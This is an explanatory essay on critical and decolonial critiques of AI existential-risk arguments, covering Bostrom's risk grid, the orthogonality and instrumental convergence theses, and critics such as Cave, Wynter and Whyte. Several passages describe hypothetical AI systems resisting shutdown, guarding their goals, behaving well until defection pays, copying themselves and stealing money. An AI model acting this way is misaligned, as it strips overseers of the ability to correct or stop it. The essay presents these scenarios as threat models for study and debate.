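# Critical and decolonial critiques of existential risk discourse about AI

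## What existential risk means and where its critics come from

An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential. Since the early 2000s, some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses such a risk. Their argument began in specialist journals and has since reached governments and the companies that build AI. From about 2016, other scholars began to dispute it, drawing on postcolonial, decolonial, feminist and critical-race thought. They questioned what people who warn of extinction mean by intelligence, whom they mean by humanity, and what they overlook about power.

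Most people who warn of existential risk from AI work in or near AI safety, the research and policy field that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, has been a large funder of that field. Many critics belong to AI ethics, which focuses on the social harms of systems already in use, such as discrimination and the exploitation of labour. The boundary is loose, and some people work in both fields. But the fields took their vocabulary from different literatures, and a reader who knows only one field can easily misjudge claims from the other.

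### Bostrom's definition and his grid of risks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), introduced the term to separate one class of disaster from all others. He described the size of a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. His later papers use "severity" for intensity. Scope and intensity together give a grid of six cells, which he filled with examples:

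| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An existential risk is one that is both global and terminal. In Bostrom's formal definition, the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A terminal harm destroys its targets or cripples them so badly that they lose most of their chance of the life they aspire to. For a single person, this could mean death, severe and permanent brain damage, or a lifetime in prison. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to live with it, however great it is.

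The grid places some enormous events outside the existential cell. A conventional world war or a decade-long Nazi-style regime would count as endurable at the global scale, since humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, and that such events could be terminal for the groups they target. His example of a local terminal harm is genocide, in which he includes the destruction of several American Indian nations. Critics would later take up this placement. He wrote that past wars, epidemics and industrial accidents were tragic for those they struck, but that for the species even the worst were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". His reason for giving existential risks their own category was partly practical. Humans learned to manage fires, epidemics and accidents by living through many of them, but nobody can learn that way from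 a disaster that leaves no one able to try again.

Probability here means the best estimate that people can make with the knowledge they have. Before the first atomic test, some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom counts the test as the first human-made existential risk because nobody could be sure at the time. In his subjective opinion, it would be misguided to put the chance that an existential disaster "will do us in" below 25 per cent. He held that even a chance of about 1 per cent would deserve very serious attention.

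The second half of the definition, on lost potential, has caused more problems than the first. Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity, by which he means a civilisation of technologically enhanced successors to present-day people. A "shriek" is a posthuman future that realises only a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable, and a "whimper" is one that slowly loses the things we value. Only the bang is extinction in the ordinary sense. Whether a future counts as a crunch or a shriek depends on a view of what humanity ought to become. Bostrom conceded that we cannot tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. On a literal reading, the definition also concerns intelligent life that began on Earth, not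 humans specifically.

Usage has varied ever since. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, a reference entry on a website for AI safety researchers, lists permanent global totalitarianism alongside human extinction. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the scientific evidence, notes that the category also includes irrecoverable collapse and some dystopias, but considers only scenarios that bear on extinction. Two people who give probabilities of existential catastrophe may therefore be estimating different things. The grid also changed. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres (2015), who later became one of the field's sharpest critics, points out that a 2008 version describes the scope of an existential risk as "transgenerational", so that it covers everyone who could ever exist as well as everyone alive.

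### The standard argument about AI

AI was one of many risks in Bostrom's 2002 paper. He listed the possible bangs roughly in order of probability and placed "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually refers to a less capable system that can do most such tasks at human level, though its definition is unsettled. In Bostrom's example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

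The reasoning behind this story came later. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed two of its steps, and most later versions of the argument follow the same course:

1. Superintelligence is possible. Engineers could in time build a system that far surpasses humans at reasoning and planning.
2. Intelligence and final goals can vary independently. A system could be extremely capable and still pursue almost any goal, including one that people find worthless. This is the orthogonality thesis.
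3. Most final goals give a capable system reasons to gain resources and to resist shutdown. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
4. A sufficiently powerful system with a badly chosen goal could therefore disempower or kill everyone.

*The Superintelligent Will* largely assumes the first step. Stuart Armstrong argued for it in *General Purpose Intelligence* while defending a narrower orthogonality thesis. He aimed to show that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. His cases include AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that nobody could build in practice, and physically possible agents.

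Much of the second step depends on what Bostrom means by "intelligence". He uses the word for "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", so it describes how well an agent reaches its ends and leaves open what those ends are. An AI could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on an island, calculating the decimals of pi, or making as many paperclips as possible. He thinks such goals would be easier to build in than anything resembling human values.

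A natural objection is that a truly intelligent being would notice if its goal was pointless or wrong. Bostrom replies with an imaginary character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning, and therefore intelligent in the sense that matters here. Likewise, even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a system might plan superbly without being able to grasp them. The reply works, but it protects the thesis by defining intelligence narrowly, as skill at finding means to ends. Anyone who thinks intelligence involves more than that will want to know why the narrow definition is the right one for describing future machines. Bostrom answers that we are trying to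 predict what systems will do, and that instrumental skill is what counts for that purpose.

The orthogonality thesis is also a claim about what is possible in principle, not about which goals engineers are likely to produce or how hard it would be to give a system the goals they intend.

The third step builds on earlier work by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. Whatever an agent's final goal, some intermediate achievements usually help it reach that goal, and Bostrom discusses five. The first is self-preservation. A system built to calculate decimals of pi can't continue if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to resist shutdown, even if it has no instinct for survival or fear of death and its designers gave it no concern for its own survival. An agent also has a reason to prevent changes to its final goal, because a future version of itself with another goal would no longer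 work towards the present one. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources, such as matter, energy and computing power, also help with most goals.

Modest goals do not obviously remove the problem. Bostrom imagines a system with the goal of making 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check its count repeatedly, with each check adding less certainty than the last. If using those resources had no downside and the system had no better use for them, it would never have a reason to stop.

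Humans might interfere with such a system, and their bodies and surroundings are made of matter it could use. It might cooperate with people as long as that served its goal, but it would stop if it came to expect more decimals of pi from a world without humans. Its good conduct until then would have been little evidence of how it would act later.

This argument gives a coherent account of how a machine could become dangerous without malice or consciousness, and without any human wishing it to. It is weakest where it moves from saying that a machine could become dangerous to saying that it probably would. Bostrom himself qualifies the third step, noting that an agent may not find expansion worthwhile if it cannot acquire resources easily or if it competes with others of similar power. His most dramatic conclusion, unlimited expansion into space, is about a system without serious rivals. The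 two theses cannot establish how likely anyone is to build such a system, or how soon.

Mainstream accounts of existential risk also cover human tyranny. One of Bostrom's "shrieks" is a world government formed by a small group of people who control the first superintelligence and choose its goals, so that the future reflects only the values of the superintelligence's owners or designers. Later arguments about AI safety have given far more attention to machines that escape control, though both concerns were there from the start.

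### What longtermism adds

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Its adherents usually reason that future people matter as much as people alive now, that there could be vastly more of them, and that some present choices will affect whether they exist and how well they live. On this view, extinction is worse than the deaths it causes, because it also prevents all later generations from existing. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) concluded that, on many theories of value, even fairly small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value (value weighted by probability). He recommended a rule he called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe.

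The four-step argument about AI does not depend on longtermism. None of its steps refers to future generations, and someone who gives no weight to the unborn could accept them all and want governments to act, because the deaths of some eight billion living people would be a catastrophe on almost any ethical view. Longtermism affects how the problem ranks against others. If the whole future is at stake, a very small probability of extinction may be enough to place AI above poverty or present discrimination. If only living people count, the ranking depends much more on how likely and how near the disaster is. An objection to longtermism can therefore weaken the claim that extinction outranks other problems without refuting any of the four steps, whereas a successful objection to the concept of intelligence would undermine the steps themselves.

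### The critics' sources

"Postcolonial" and "decolonial" refer to two different bodies of scholarship, though writers on AI often use the words as synonyms. Postcolonial studies grew up largely in departments of literature and history after Edward Said's *Orientalism* (1978), and its central cases are the British and French empires in Asia, Africa and the Middle East. A typical postcolonial study might examine how British officials described Indians and how Indian writers answered them. Decolonial theory comes largely from Latin America, and its account of colonialism starts with the conquest of the Americas. Decolonial scholars hold that European capitalism, science and ideas of reason developed together with that conquest, and they look for ways of knowing and living outside the resulting order. They might question, for example, why a university in Lima teaches Descartes as philosophy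 and Andean thought as folklore.

Coloniality, the central concept of decolonial theory, comes from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano. His essay *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality* (Quijano, 2007), which first appeared in Spanish in the early 1990s, distinguishes it from colonialism. Colonialism is formal political rule by one society over another, and it had ended in most colonies by the late twentieth century. Coloniality means the patterns of power, knowledge and racial ranking that colonial rule created and that outlasted it. Colonisers sorted the world's population into races and distributed work accordingly, with wages for some and serfdom or slavery for others. Quijano observes that most of the world's exploited people still belong to the groups that colonisers classified as inferior.

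Quijano's account of knowledge matters just as much for the later debate about AI. Colonisers took what they could use from the people they conquered, for example in mining and agriculture, and suppressed those people's own ways of producing knowledge. European thinkers then came to regard Europe as the home of reason and other cultures as things for Europeans to study. In Quijano's plainest example, Western artists drew inspiration from African sculpture, but Western culture classed it as exotic and did not grant it the rank of European art. Such a ranking can persist without colonial rule. Quijano calls coloniality the main framework of domination for five hundred years, but says it does not account for every form of exploitation or domination. His essay is a broad historical sketch, so a critic who applies it to a particular technology still has to show how the old ranking operates there.

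The Jamaican writer and philosopher Sylvia Wynter extended this analysis to the idea of the human. In *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom* (2003), she argues that a Western, bourgeois conception of the human, which she calls "Man", has come to pass for the human as such. She calls this substitution "overrepresentation". Medieval Christians had defined the human being in religious terms, as a sinner in need of the Church. Renaissance thinkers redefined the human as a rational being, the political subject of a state. This definition depended on a contrast with people who supposedly lacked reason, and Europeans cast the Indigenous peoples of the Americas and enslaved Africans in that role. From the nineteenth century, a second version of Man took over, a biological organism shaped by natural selection, and people began to read a group's wealth or poverty as a sign of whether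 nature had favoured it.

Wynter's simplest example of this mechanism comes from Linnaeus, the eighteenth-century Swedish naturalist, who classified Europeans as governed by law and Africans as governed by caprice. He presented a European self-image as a finding of natural history, and anyone who accepted it would conclude that Africans needed others to govern them.

Wynter credits the same redefinition of the human with opening the way to modern natural science, so she does not treat it as simply a mistake. She describes the struggle of the new millennium as one between securing the well-being of Man and securing that of the human species as a whole, and she counts climate change as part of it, so she does not object to concern for the species. Her evidence consists mainly of what learned Europeans wrote over five centuries. This evidence supports suspicion of the word "humanity" when powerful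 people use it, but a critic must still show that the suspicion is justified in each case.

The critics took the idea of situated knowledge from feminist philosophy of science. It holds that people produce all knowledge from some social position, including knowledge they present as neutral. Donna Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, attacked what she called "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". She illustrated it with the pictures of the outer planets in a National Geographic centenary volume. Technicians assembled these pictures from digital signals sent across space and enhanced the colours, so what looks like a snapshot depends on instruments, money and many choices.

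Haraway explicitly rejects relativism, the claim that every opinion is as good as any other, though this idea is often mistaken for it. She calls relativism a god trick too, because the relativist pretends to stand everywhere equally and so answers for no position in particular. She wants better descriptions of a real world, and thinks people reach them by stating where they stand and letting others hold them to account. She sees good reason to trust the view from below over the view of the powerful, but warns that the standpoints of subjugated people are not "innocent" and need critical examination like any other. By her standard, pointing out that a forecast of extinction comes from a philosopher in Oxford or an engineer in San Francisco is a fair beginning, but it does not refute the forecast.

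Critical race theory began in the 1970s and 1980s among legal scholars in the United States, including Derrick Bell and Kimberlé Crenshaw. They argued that racial ranking is built into institutions and can persist through rules that never mention race. Mortgage lending is the usual example. From the 1930s, the Federal Housing Administration refused to insure loans in many Black neighbourhoods, while white families bought homes with its help and passed the gains on to their children. Congress outlawed housing discrimination in 1968, but a bank that now looks only at savings and family wealth will still tend to turn away more Black applicants, even if no one at the bank intends it. Scholars in AI ethics found the same pattern in software trained on past decisions like these, which is one reason the theory spread so easily to debates about AI.

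Critics contest three assumptions that they find in warnings of extinction. The first is that intelligence is a single general capacity that comes in degrees and, beyond a certain level, brings control over everyone who has less of it. The second is that humanity is a single subject with a common future and a common potential to lose. The third is that the main danger comes from what a machine might do once it escapes human control, and not from the people and companies that own and direct it.

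## Intelligence as a single ranking: historical and feminist critiques to 2020

In June 2016 the *New York Times* published "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem" by Kate Crawford, a researcher on the social effects of technology. She wrote that "currently the loudest voices debating the potential dangers of superintelligence are affluent white men". She suggested that a machine that outranked them might be the greatest threat such men could imagine, but that software already discriminated against other people. One of her examples was a Google photo application that had labelled Black people as gorillas. The article was an early attempt to bring this complaint to general readers. Crawford focused mainly on who was speaking and what they overlooked, and did little to question the concept of intelligence.

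In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020), a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, examines how people have used the idea of intelligence rather than what intelligence is, and argues that they have used it to justify power. In an earlier magazine essay, *Intelligence*, he wrote that calling someone intelligent or unintelligent is always also a judgment about what that person is permitted to do.

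### A scale for ranking people

Cave's history begins with Plato, who proposed that philosophers should rule, a radical idea at the time. His pupil Aristotle appealed to differences in mental ability to defend existing arrangements. In the *Politics*, he argued that some people are fit from birth to rule and others to obey, and that a man who lacks reason is "a slave by nature". He held that men who work with their minds have more reason than men who work with their bodies, men have more than women, and humans have more than other animals. He also claimed that in each case the lower party is better off under a master.

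This view did not prevail for most of the next two thousand years. Christian Europe valued piety above cleverness, and kings claimed their thrones by descent or divine right. Cave dates the revival to the seventeenth century and gives mainly political reasons for it. Republicans wanted to replace hereditary rulers with what Thomas Jefferson called "a natural aristocracy" of virtue and talents. Colonising powers needed to justify conquest and enslavement. The claim that colonised peoples lacked reason, which Wynter also traces, let Europeans present taking these peoples' land as a duty. Europeans used superior technology to conquer, and they also took that technology as proof that their intellect entitled them to do so.

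Cave emphasizes a shift from the idea that every human being possesses a mind wholly and equally, at least at birth, to the idea that the mind is a faculty some people have more of than others. Nineteenth-century scientists tried to quantify the difference. They first measured skulls, but the facts did not support the ranking and the effort collapsed. The English scientist Francis Galton then set out to show, in *Hereditary Genius* (1869), that mental ability is inherited and determines who succeeds. He coined the word "eugenics" for the project of improving the human stock, and he wanted to discourage the poor from having children.

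In 1905, Alfred Binet designed the first test that resembles a modern IQ test, which was meant to find French schoolchildren who needed special education. American psychologists in the eugenics movement turned it into a general ranking. Lewis Terman of Stanford published his version in 1916 and predicted that testing would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence". During the First World War, these psychologists tested 1.75 million US Army recruits. Carl Brigham of Princeton used the results to place the "Nordic race group" at the top and Black Americans at the bottom. He later admitted that his analysis of racial difference was baseless, but by then it had contributed to much stricter immigration laws.

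Officials also used intelligence tests to help decide who could have children. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution. The evidence against her included a mental age of nine on Terman's test. More than 70,000 people were forcibly sterilised in the United States during the twentieth century, according to a book review in the New Statesman (2022). Norway and Sweden legalised eugenic sterilisation in 1934 and 1935, and Sweden did not require consent until 1976. Few Catholic countries applied eugenic ideas, which suggests that belief in a scale of intelligence was not enough to produce such laws.

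### From the scale to the fear of machines

Cave thinks this history helps explain why people fear superintelligence. For centuries, Western thinkers taught that the more intelligent are natural masters and the less intelligent natural slaves. People who have absorbed that idea will expect a more intelligent machine to enslave them. Men who owe their position to a claim of superior intelligence have the most to lose, which would explain Crawford's observation. These men must either yield to the machine or give up the principle that intelligence entitles anyone to rule. People they dominate may be less alarmed, since they already live under self-declared superiors.

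Cave also objects to how much AI researchers credit to intelligence. In 2014 Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark, Stuart Russell and Frank Wilczek wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". Cave replies that this is true only if "intelligence" covers every human talent. He cites the psychologist Ian Deary, who notes that intelligence tests do not measure creativity, wisdom, leadership or altruism. Praise of intelligence can also affect who enters a profession. One American study found fewer women and African Americans in academic fields where people prize "brilliance", including computer science.

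The historical part of this case is well supported. The link to superintelligence is a hypothesis, and Cave presents it as one. If it is right, people outside the old elite should worry less about such machines, but he offers no survey showing that they do. Tracing a fear to its origin does not refute it, just as naming a forecaster's social position does not refute the forecast, and Cave does not claim to have refuted the danger. He takes no position on the science of general intelligence and does not ask anyone to abandon the word "intelligence". In *AI vs IQ*, his review of a book on the "technological singularity", Cave wrote that he "used to be a sceptic" about this supposed point at which machine intelligence takes history into an unfathomable phase.

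### White robots and conquered masters

Cave and his colleague Kanta Dihal then looked for the same ranking in the way people picture AI. Cave and Dihal (2020), in *The Whiteness of AI*, argue that the English-speaking West mostly imagines intelligent machines as white, in colour, in ethnicity or in both. They use four kinds of evidence:

- **Robots.** Common research robots such as Nao and Pepper have white casings. Sophia, a humanoid robot with a White woman's features, received Saudi citizenship in 2017.
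- **Virtual assistants.** These have no faces, but they have accents and dialects. A former Apple employee recalled working on Australian, Singaporean and Indian English for Siri and asking about African American English. His boss replied that Apple products were "for the premium market".
- **Stock images.** Cave and Dihal ran two Google image searches in April 2020, using an anonymous browser so that their own search histories would not affect the results. The human hands and humanoid robots that came up for "artificial intelligence" were white, and a search for "artificial intelligence robot" produced an even stronger pattern.
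- **Film and television.** White actors played the Terminator, the replicants of *Blade Runner* and Ava in *Ex Machina*, and a White actor voiced HAL 9000.

Viewers seem to see race in machines. Cave and Dihal cite experiments in which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues recoloured pictures of the Nao robot to match the skin tones of Black and White people. When asked about the robot's race, 53 to 70 per cent of participants chose the one that matched its colouring, and only 7 to 20 per cent chose "does not apply".

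Cave and Dihal conclude that people picture AI as White because Western culture associates intelligence, professional work and power with White people. They accept that White designers making machines that look like themselves may partly explain the pattern, but they point out that the same industries often portray aliens as non-White. For example, Ming the Merciless, the villain of *Flash Gordon*, is an East Asian stereotype. They also suggest that a White robot servant allows a White household to imagine a life of leisure without the women of colour who now do much of its domestic work.

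Cave and Dihal therefore argue that in stories of machine uprisings, White audiences imagine their superior conquerors as exaggerated versions of themselves, because they cannot imagine losing to people they regard as inferior. *Blade Runner*, for example, borrows its plot from stories of slave rebellion but casts White actors as the rebels.

Cave and Dihal call their methods qualitative and interpretive. The pattern they describe is easy to recognise, but their evidence cannot establish which explanation of it is right. Hollywood has cast White actors in most leading roles of every kind, so the Whiteness of its androids may need little special explanation. The comparison with aliens is the closest thing to a control, but it is based on only a handful of characters.

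In *More than Skin Deep*, Park (2021) called for an analysis that treats gender and other variables together with whiteness. *Ex Machina* shows why such an analysis is needed, since besides Ava it features Kyoko, a silent servant android with East Asian features who helps to kill her maker. Cave and Dihal replied in *Race and AI* that White people and White-looking machines get a broad range of roles while people of colour get a few stereotyped ones. Kyoko's silence and servitude fit that account, though her part in the killing fits it less well.

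Quillette's hostile reply, *The White of the AI* (2021), objected that the essence of AI is the automation of mathematics and logic, not oppression. This doesn't answer Cave and Dihal, who write about how people portray and imagine AI. But it does point to a limit of their argument, because some risk scenarios don't depend on AI having a human face or a wish to rule. In Bostrom's example, a machine with neither kills everyone while calculating decimals of pi.

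### Minds without bodies or company

Feminist scholars had begun to criticise AI's model of the mind decades earlier. They asked which activities AI researchers counted as thinking, and who usually performed the activities those researchers excluded.

In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in California, described how people used a photocopier with a computerised help system. The designers had assumed that a user forms a plan and carries it out step by step, but people improvised, talked to each other and reacted to whatever the copier did next. The help system could register only a few of their actions, such as pressing a button, so it often misidentified what they were doing. Suchman concluded that people draw on plans when they act, but that plans do not determine what they do. In *Human–Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), she added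 that designers of humanlike machines tend to copy one picture of the human being, the autonomous rational individual, and to hide the human labour that keeps the machines working.

Alison Adam, a British scholar of computing, examined two large AI projects in *Artificial Knowing* (1998). Engineers on the Cyc project tried to give a computer common sense by entering a huge number of statements that everyone supposedly knows, and Adam asked who "everyone" was. Soar, a general problem-solving system, grew out of studies of how people solve logic and chess puzzles, and the subjects were largely young male students. Neither project had much room for knowledge that people show by doing something well, such as looking after a baby. Women do most of that work, so a theory that ignores this kind of knowledge leaves out much of what women know.

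In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles traces how scientists after the Second World War came to treat information as a pattern that could move from one body to another unchanged. She starts from the roboticist Hans Moravec's proposal that a person's mind could be transferred into a computer. Hayles objects that information always exists in some material form, and that human thought depends on the body.

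These arguments bear on the extinction case in two ways. First, they suggest that a mind without a body or a social life might never reach superhuman ability, which would undermine the claim that superintelligence is possible. This view was reasonable given the AI of the 1980s, but it has since become less plausible. Chess programs surpassed every human player without having either, and language models have shown wide competence outside games. Second, the arguments imply that people who speak of "human-level" intelligence have already chosen which human abilities to count. Later progress in AI does not weaken this objection.

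### Defining intelligence by goals

People who warn of extinction can reply that their argument does not depend on ranking people by intelligence. Many of them define intelligence in terms of goals, without mentioning reason or humans. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter collected definitions from psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) similarly defines an entity as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived.

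Legg and Hutter explicitly reject IQ as a model for machines because an IQ score compares one person with a population, and they wanted an absolute measure. They do quote Binet and Terman, which supports part of Cave's history. But they dismiss Terman's definition of intelligence, the ability to carry on abstract thinking, because it only shifts the problem to defining abstract thinking.

Their mathematical version nevertheless produces a single number for each agent:

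Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent and μ is an environment, anything from a guessing game to a complicated world. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, up to a maximum of 1. K is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate whose rewards stay within that limit. An agent scores well if it earns a lot of reward in many environments, and simple environments count for more than complicated ones.

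Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call this definition "non-anthropocentric" but admit that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter base its weighting of environments on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attention to decision-making but rejects this justification. Legg and Hutter also say that different cultures emphasise different abilities, and that how to weight them is a fundamental problem that would return in their formal definition. Defining intelligence by goals therefore does not produce a ranking until someone decides how much each environment matters.

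Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that such decisions are value judgements. They describe intelligence as a "thick" concept, which both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. Definitions of AGI also add a view of what is worth building. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which implies that other work matters less. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Google DeepMind researchers, leaves out physical tasks without explaining why, although these are no harder to measure than mental ones. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested a very different test, in which a machine must enter an average American home and make coffee.

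Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also question whether intelligence is only skill at reaching goals. It could also include the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing. Engineers who adopted that definition might build machines that can object to their instructions, and whether anyone should want such machines is again a question of values. *Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), by Blili-Hamelin and a larger group, argues that the term "AGI" creates an illusion of agreement and that researchers should pursue more specific and more varied goals.

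Their survey of definitions also complicates the feminist criticism that intelligence is treated as solitary. Most tests of AI measure one system working alone, but Bostrom counts firms, academic communities and humanity as forms of collective intelligence. He also denies that a machine must be "general" to match human performance. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a good case that the meaning of "AGI" depends on what people value. But the danger of a particular system does not depend on those values in the same way, because a machine that can disable a power grid can do so whatever people call it.

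### One word in two senses

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the extinction argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both are true "under the right interpretation", but that each needs a different meaning of "intelligence". The first premise concerns general intelligence, a broad ability like that of humans, but greater. The second concerns instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to ends, as in Bostrom's definition. If the word changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

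They then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, a machine that exceeds humans in virtually every domain should be able to reflect on its goals and sometimes revise them for ethical reasons, as humans can. It is then no longer obvious that the machine could keep just any goal.

Suppose instead that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Programs with superhuman instrumental skill already exist for chess and Go, but they have no information about anything beyond the board. To threaten anyone, such a program would also have to take into account its power supply, its opponent and its off switch. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to follow an order, with a general, who must also decide which battles matter, and a program that could consider so much more would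 begin to resemble the general.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. Believers in the standard argument assume that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but apparently not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why it could have the first thought but not the second. They accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, and add that they could well be wrong about the larger argument.

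The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The Go program could consider both thoughts, but its only standard for judging whether another goal is better is winning at Go, so it will usually keep its goal, for the reason Bostrom gave. Häggström allows for exceptions, as when a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless a paperclip-making machine changes its goal.

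Häggström concedes that his reply fails if three disputed philosophical claims are all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and an agent that knows them must act on them. He doubts that all three are true but gives the combination some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it. He also admits that his argument is somewhat circular, because he assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of the theory he is defending.

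Häggström has the better logical argument, because understanding a moral claim is different from caring about it. A skilled con artist, for example, can understand that fraud is wrong and commit it anyway. Müller and Cannon's doubt remains as an engineering question about whether a system built for a narrow task would come to treat the rest of the world as relevant, and whether it would have a fixed final goal at all. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post from within the movement on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people who cite the orthogonality thesis often infer that hostile AI is likely from the fact that it is possible.

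Häggström writes in a footnote that intelligence is "a multidimensional phenomenon". This matters more for Cave's critique than anything in the main dispute, because it means a defender of the extinction argument can give up the idea that intelligence falls on a single scale and still keep the argument.

### A machine that can hack but cannot care

An AI system could break into computer networks better than any human team and still be poor at care work. It might not notice that an old man who says he has eaten has not, and it might be unable to calm a frightened child or lift anyone out of bed. Nobody can say whether such a system is more intelligent than a nurse without first deciding how much hacking and nursing count. A company that goes by economic value will compare what the two activities earn, and much care work is unpaid. The critics are right that an overall rank would mostly reflect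 whose work the ranker values.

The system could still be very dangerous. If being shut down would stop it from achieving a goal, it could copy itself onto other computers, steal money and take over more computing power. It could do all this without outranking the nurse. The example therefore supports the defenders' most important point, that the danger comes from competence at particular things. The system's weaknesses might even add to the danger. A blog post from Cambridge University Press, *Warning Intelligence Not Included* (2017), argued that the real worry is autonomous systems with too little intelligence, since a system needs intelligence to learn what other people value.

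A machine that can hack computers is still far from being able to cause human extinction. Someone has to maintain the power stations and replace broken hardware, which is physical work. By Bostrom's own account of instrumental goals, a machine that relies on human workers has a reason to keep them alive, though no reason to leave them free. It would need capable robots to replace them. Until then, it would have to control them through persuasion and intimidation, which takes some of the same understanding of people that a good carer has.

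Defining superintelligence as superiority in virtually all domains assumes every ability at once, which obscures what the argument for existential risk has to show. Without the single scale, a defender of that argument has to say which abilities would be enough to overpower humanity, and why one system, or several acting together, would have all of them. Cave's history gives a good reason to insist on those details. European colonisers credited their victories to superior intellect, though disease, weapons and local allies were responsible for much of their success.

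## Whose world ends: colonial history and the idea of humanity, 2017–2021

Many of the peoples whom Europeans conquered did not survive. Those who did often lost their land, most of their relatives and the institutions that held their societies together. Between about 2017 and 2021, several scholars used this history to question how writers on existential risk use the word "humanity". They argued that these writers treat humanity as a single subject whose great catastrophe is still to come, although many peoples have already lost their worlds.

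### Living after a catastrophe

Kyle Whyte, a philosopher and enrolled member of the Citizen Potawatomi Nation, developed this argument about climate change, not AI. In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018), he discusses novels, journalism and academic work that depict a future of rationing, mass extinction and social unrest on a warming planet. He points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured ecosystem collapse, economic ruin and forced relocation under colonial rule. The title of one of his earlier essays, *Our Ancestors' Dystopia Now* (2016), expresses the same idea.

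In *Climate change an unprecedentedly old catastrophe*, Whyte (2019) uses his own people, the Potawatomi, as his main example. He recounts how the United States forced some of them to move in the nineteenth century from the Great Lakes to what are now Kansas and Oklahoma, where they had to adapt quickly to a different climate and unfamiliar plants and animals. Settlers later took land there too, opened coal mines and oil wells, and farmed in ways that left the soil vulnerable to drought, which led to the Dust Bowl of the 1930s. Indigenous people in Oklahoma now worry about drought again, this time because of climate change.

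Whyte concludes that when settlers call climate change unprecedented, they are imagining the loss of their own way of life, which is "already an Indigenous ecological dystopia". He calls fear of ecological catastrophe warranted, but objects that crisis thinking hides why some people are in more danger than others. For example, rising seas threaten some Arctic and Gulf Coast communities only because they had to give up a more mobile life and live permanently on small islands to make way for US settlement.

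He also reports from his conversations with Preston Hardison, a policy analyst for the Tulalip Tribes, that when colonisation cuts a people off from an animal that matters to them, the loss can be comparable to that animal's extinction. A biologist would record no extinction as long as the species survived elsewhere.

Whyte's argument applies only partly to AI. Every hardship Whyte lists has survivors who can describe it, but human extinction would leave none, so in that sense it would be unprecedented. However, Bostrom's definition of existential risk also covers a permanent and drastic loss of potential. Colonised peoples know a great deal about losing control of their future, so researchers who study such losses have good reason to learn from these peoples.

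### The conquest of the Americas on Bostrom's grid

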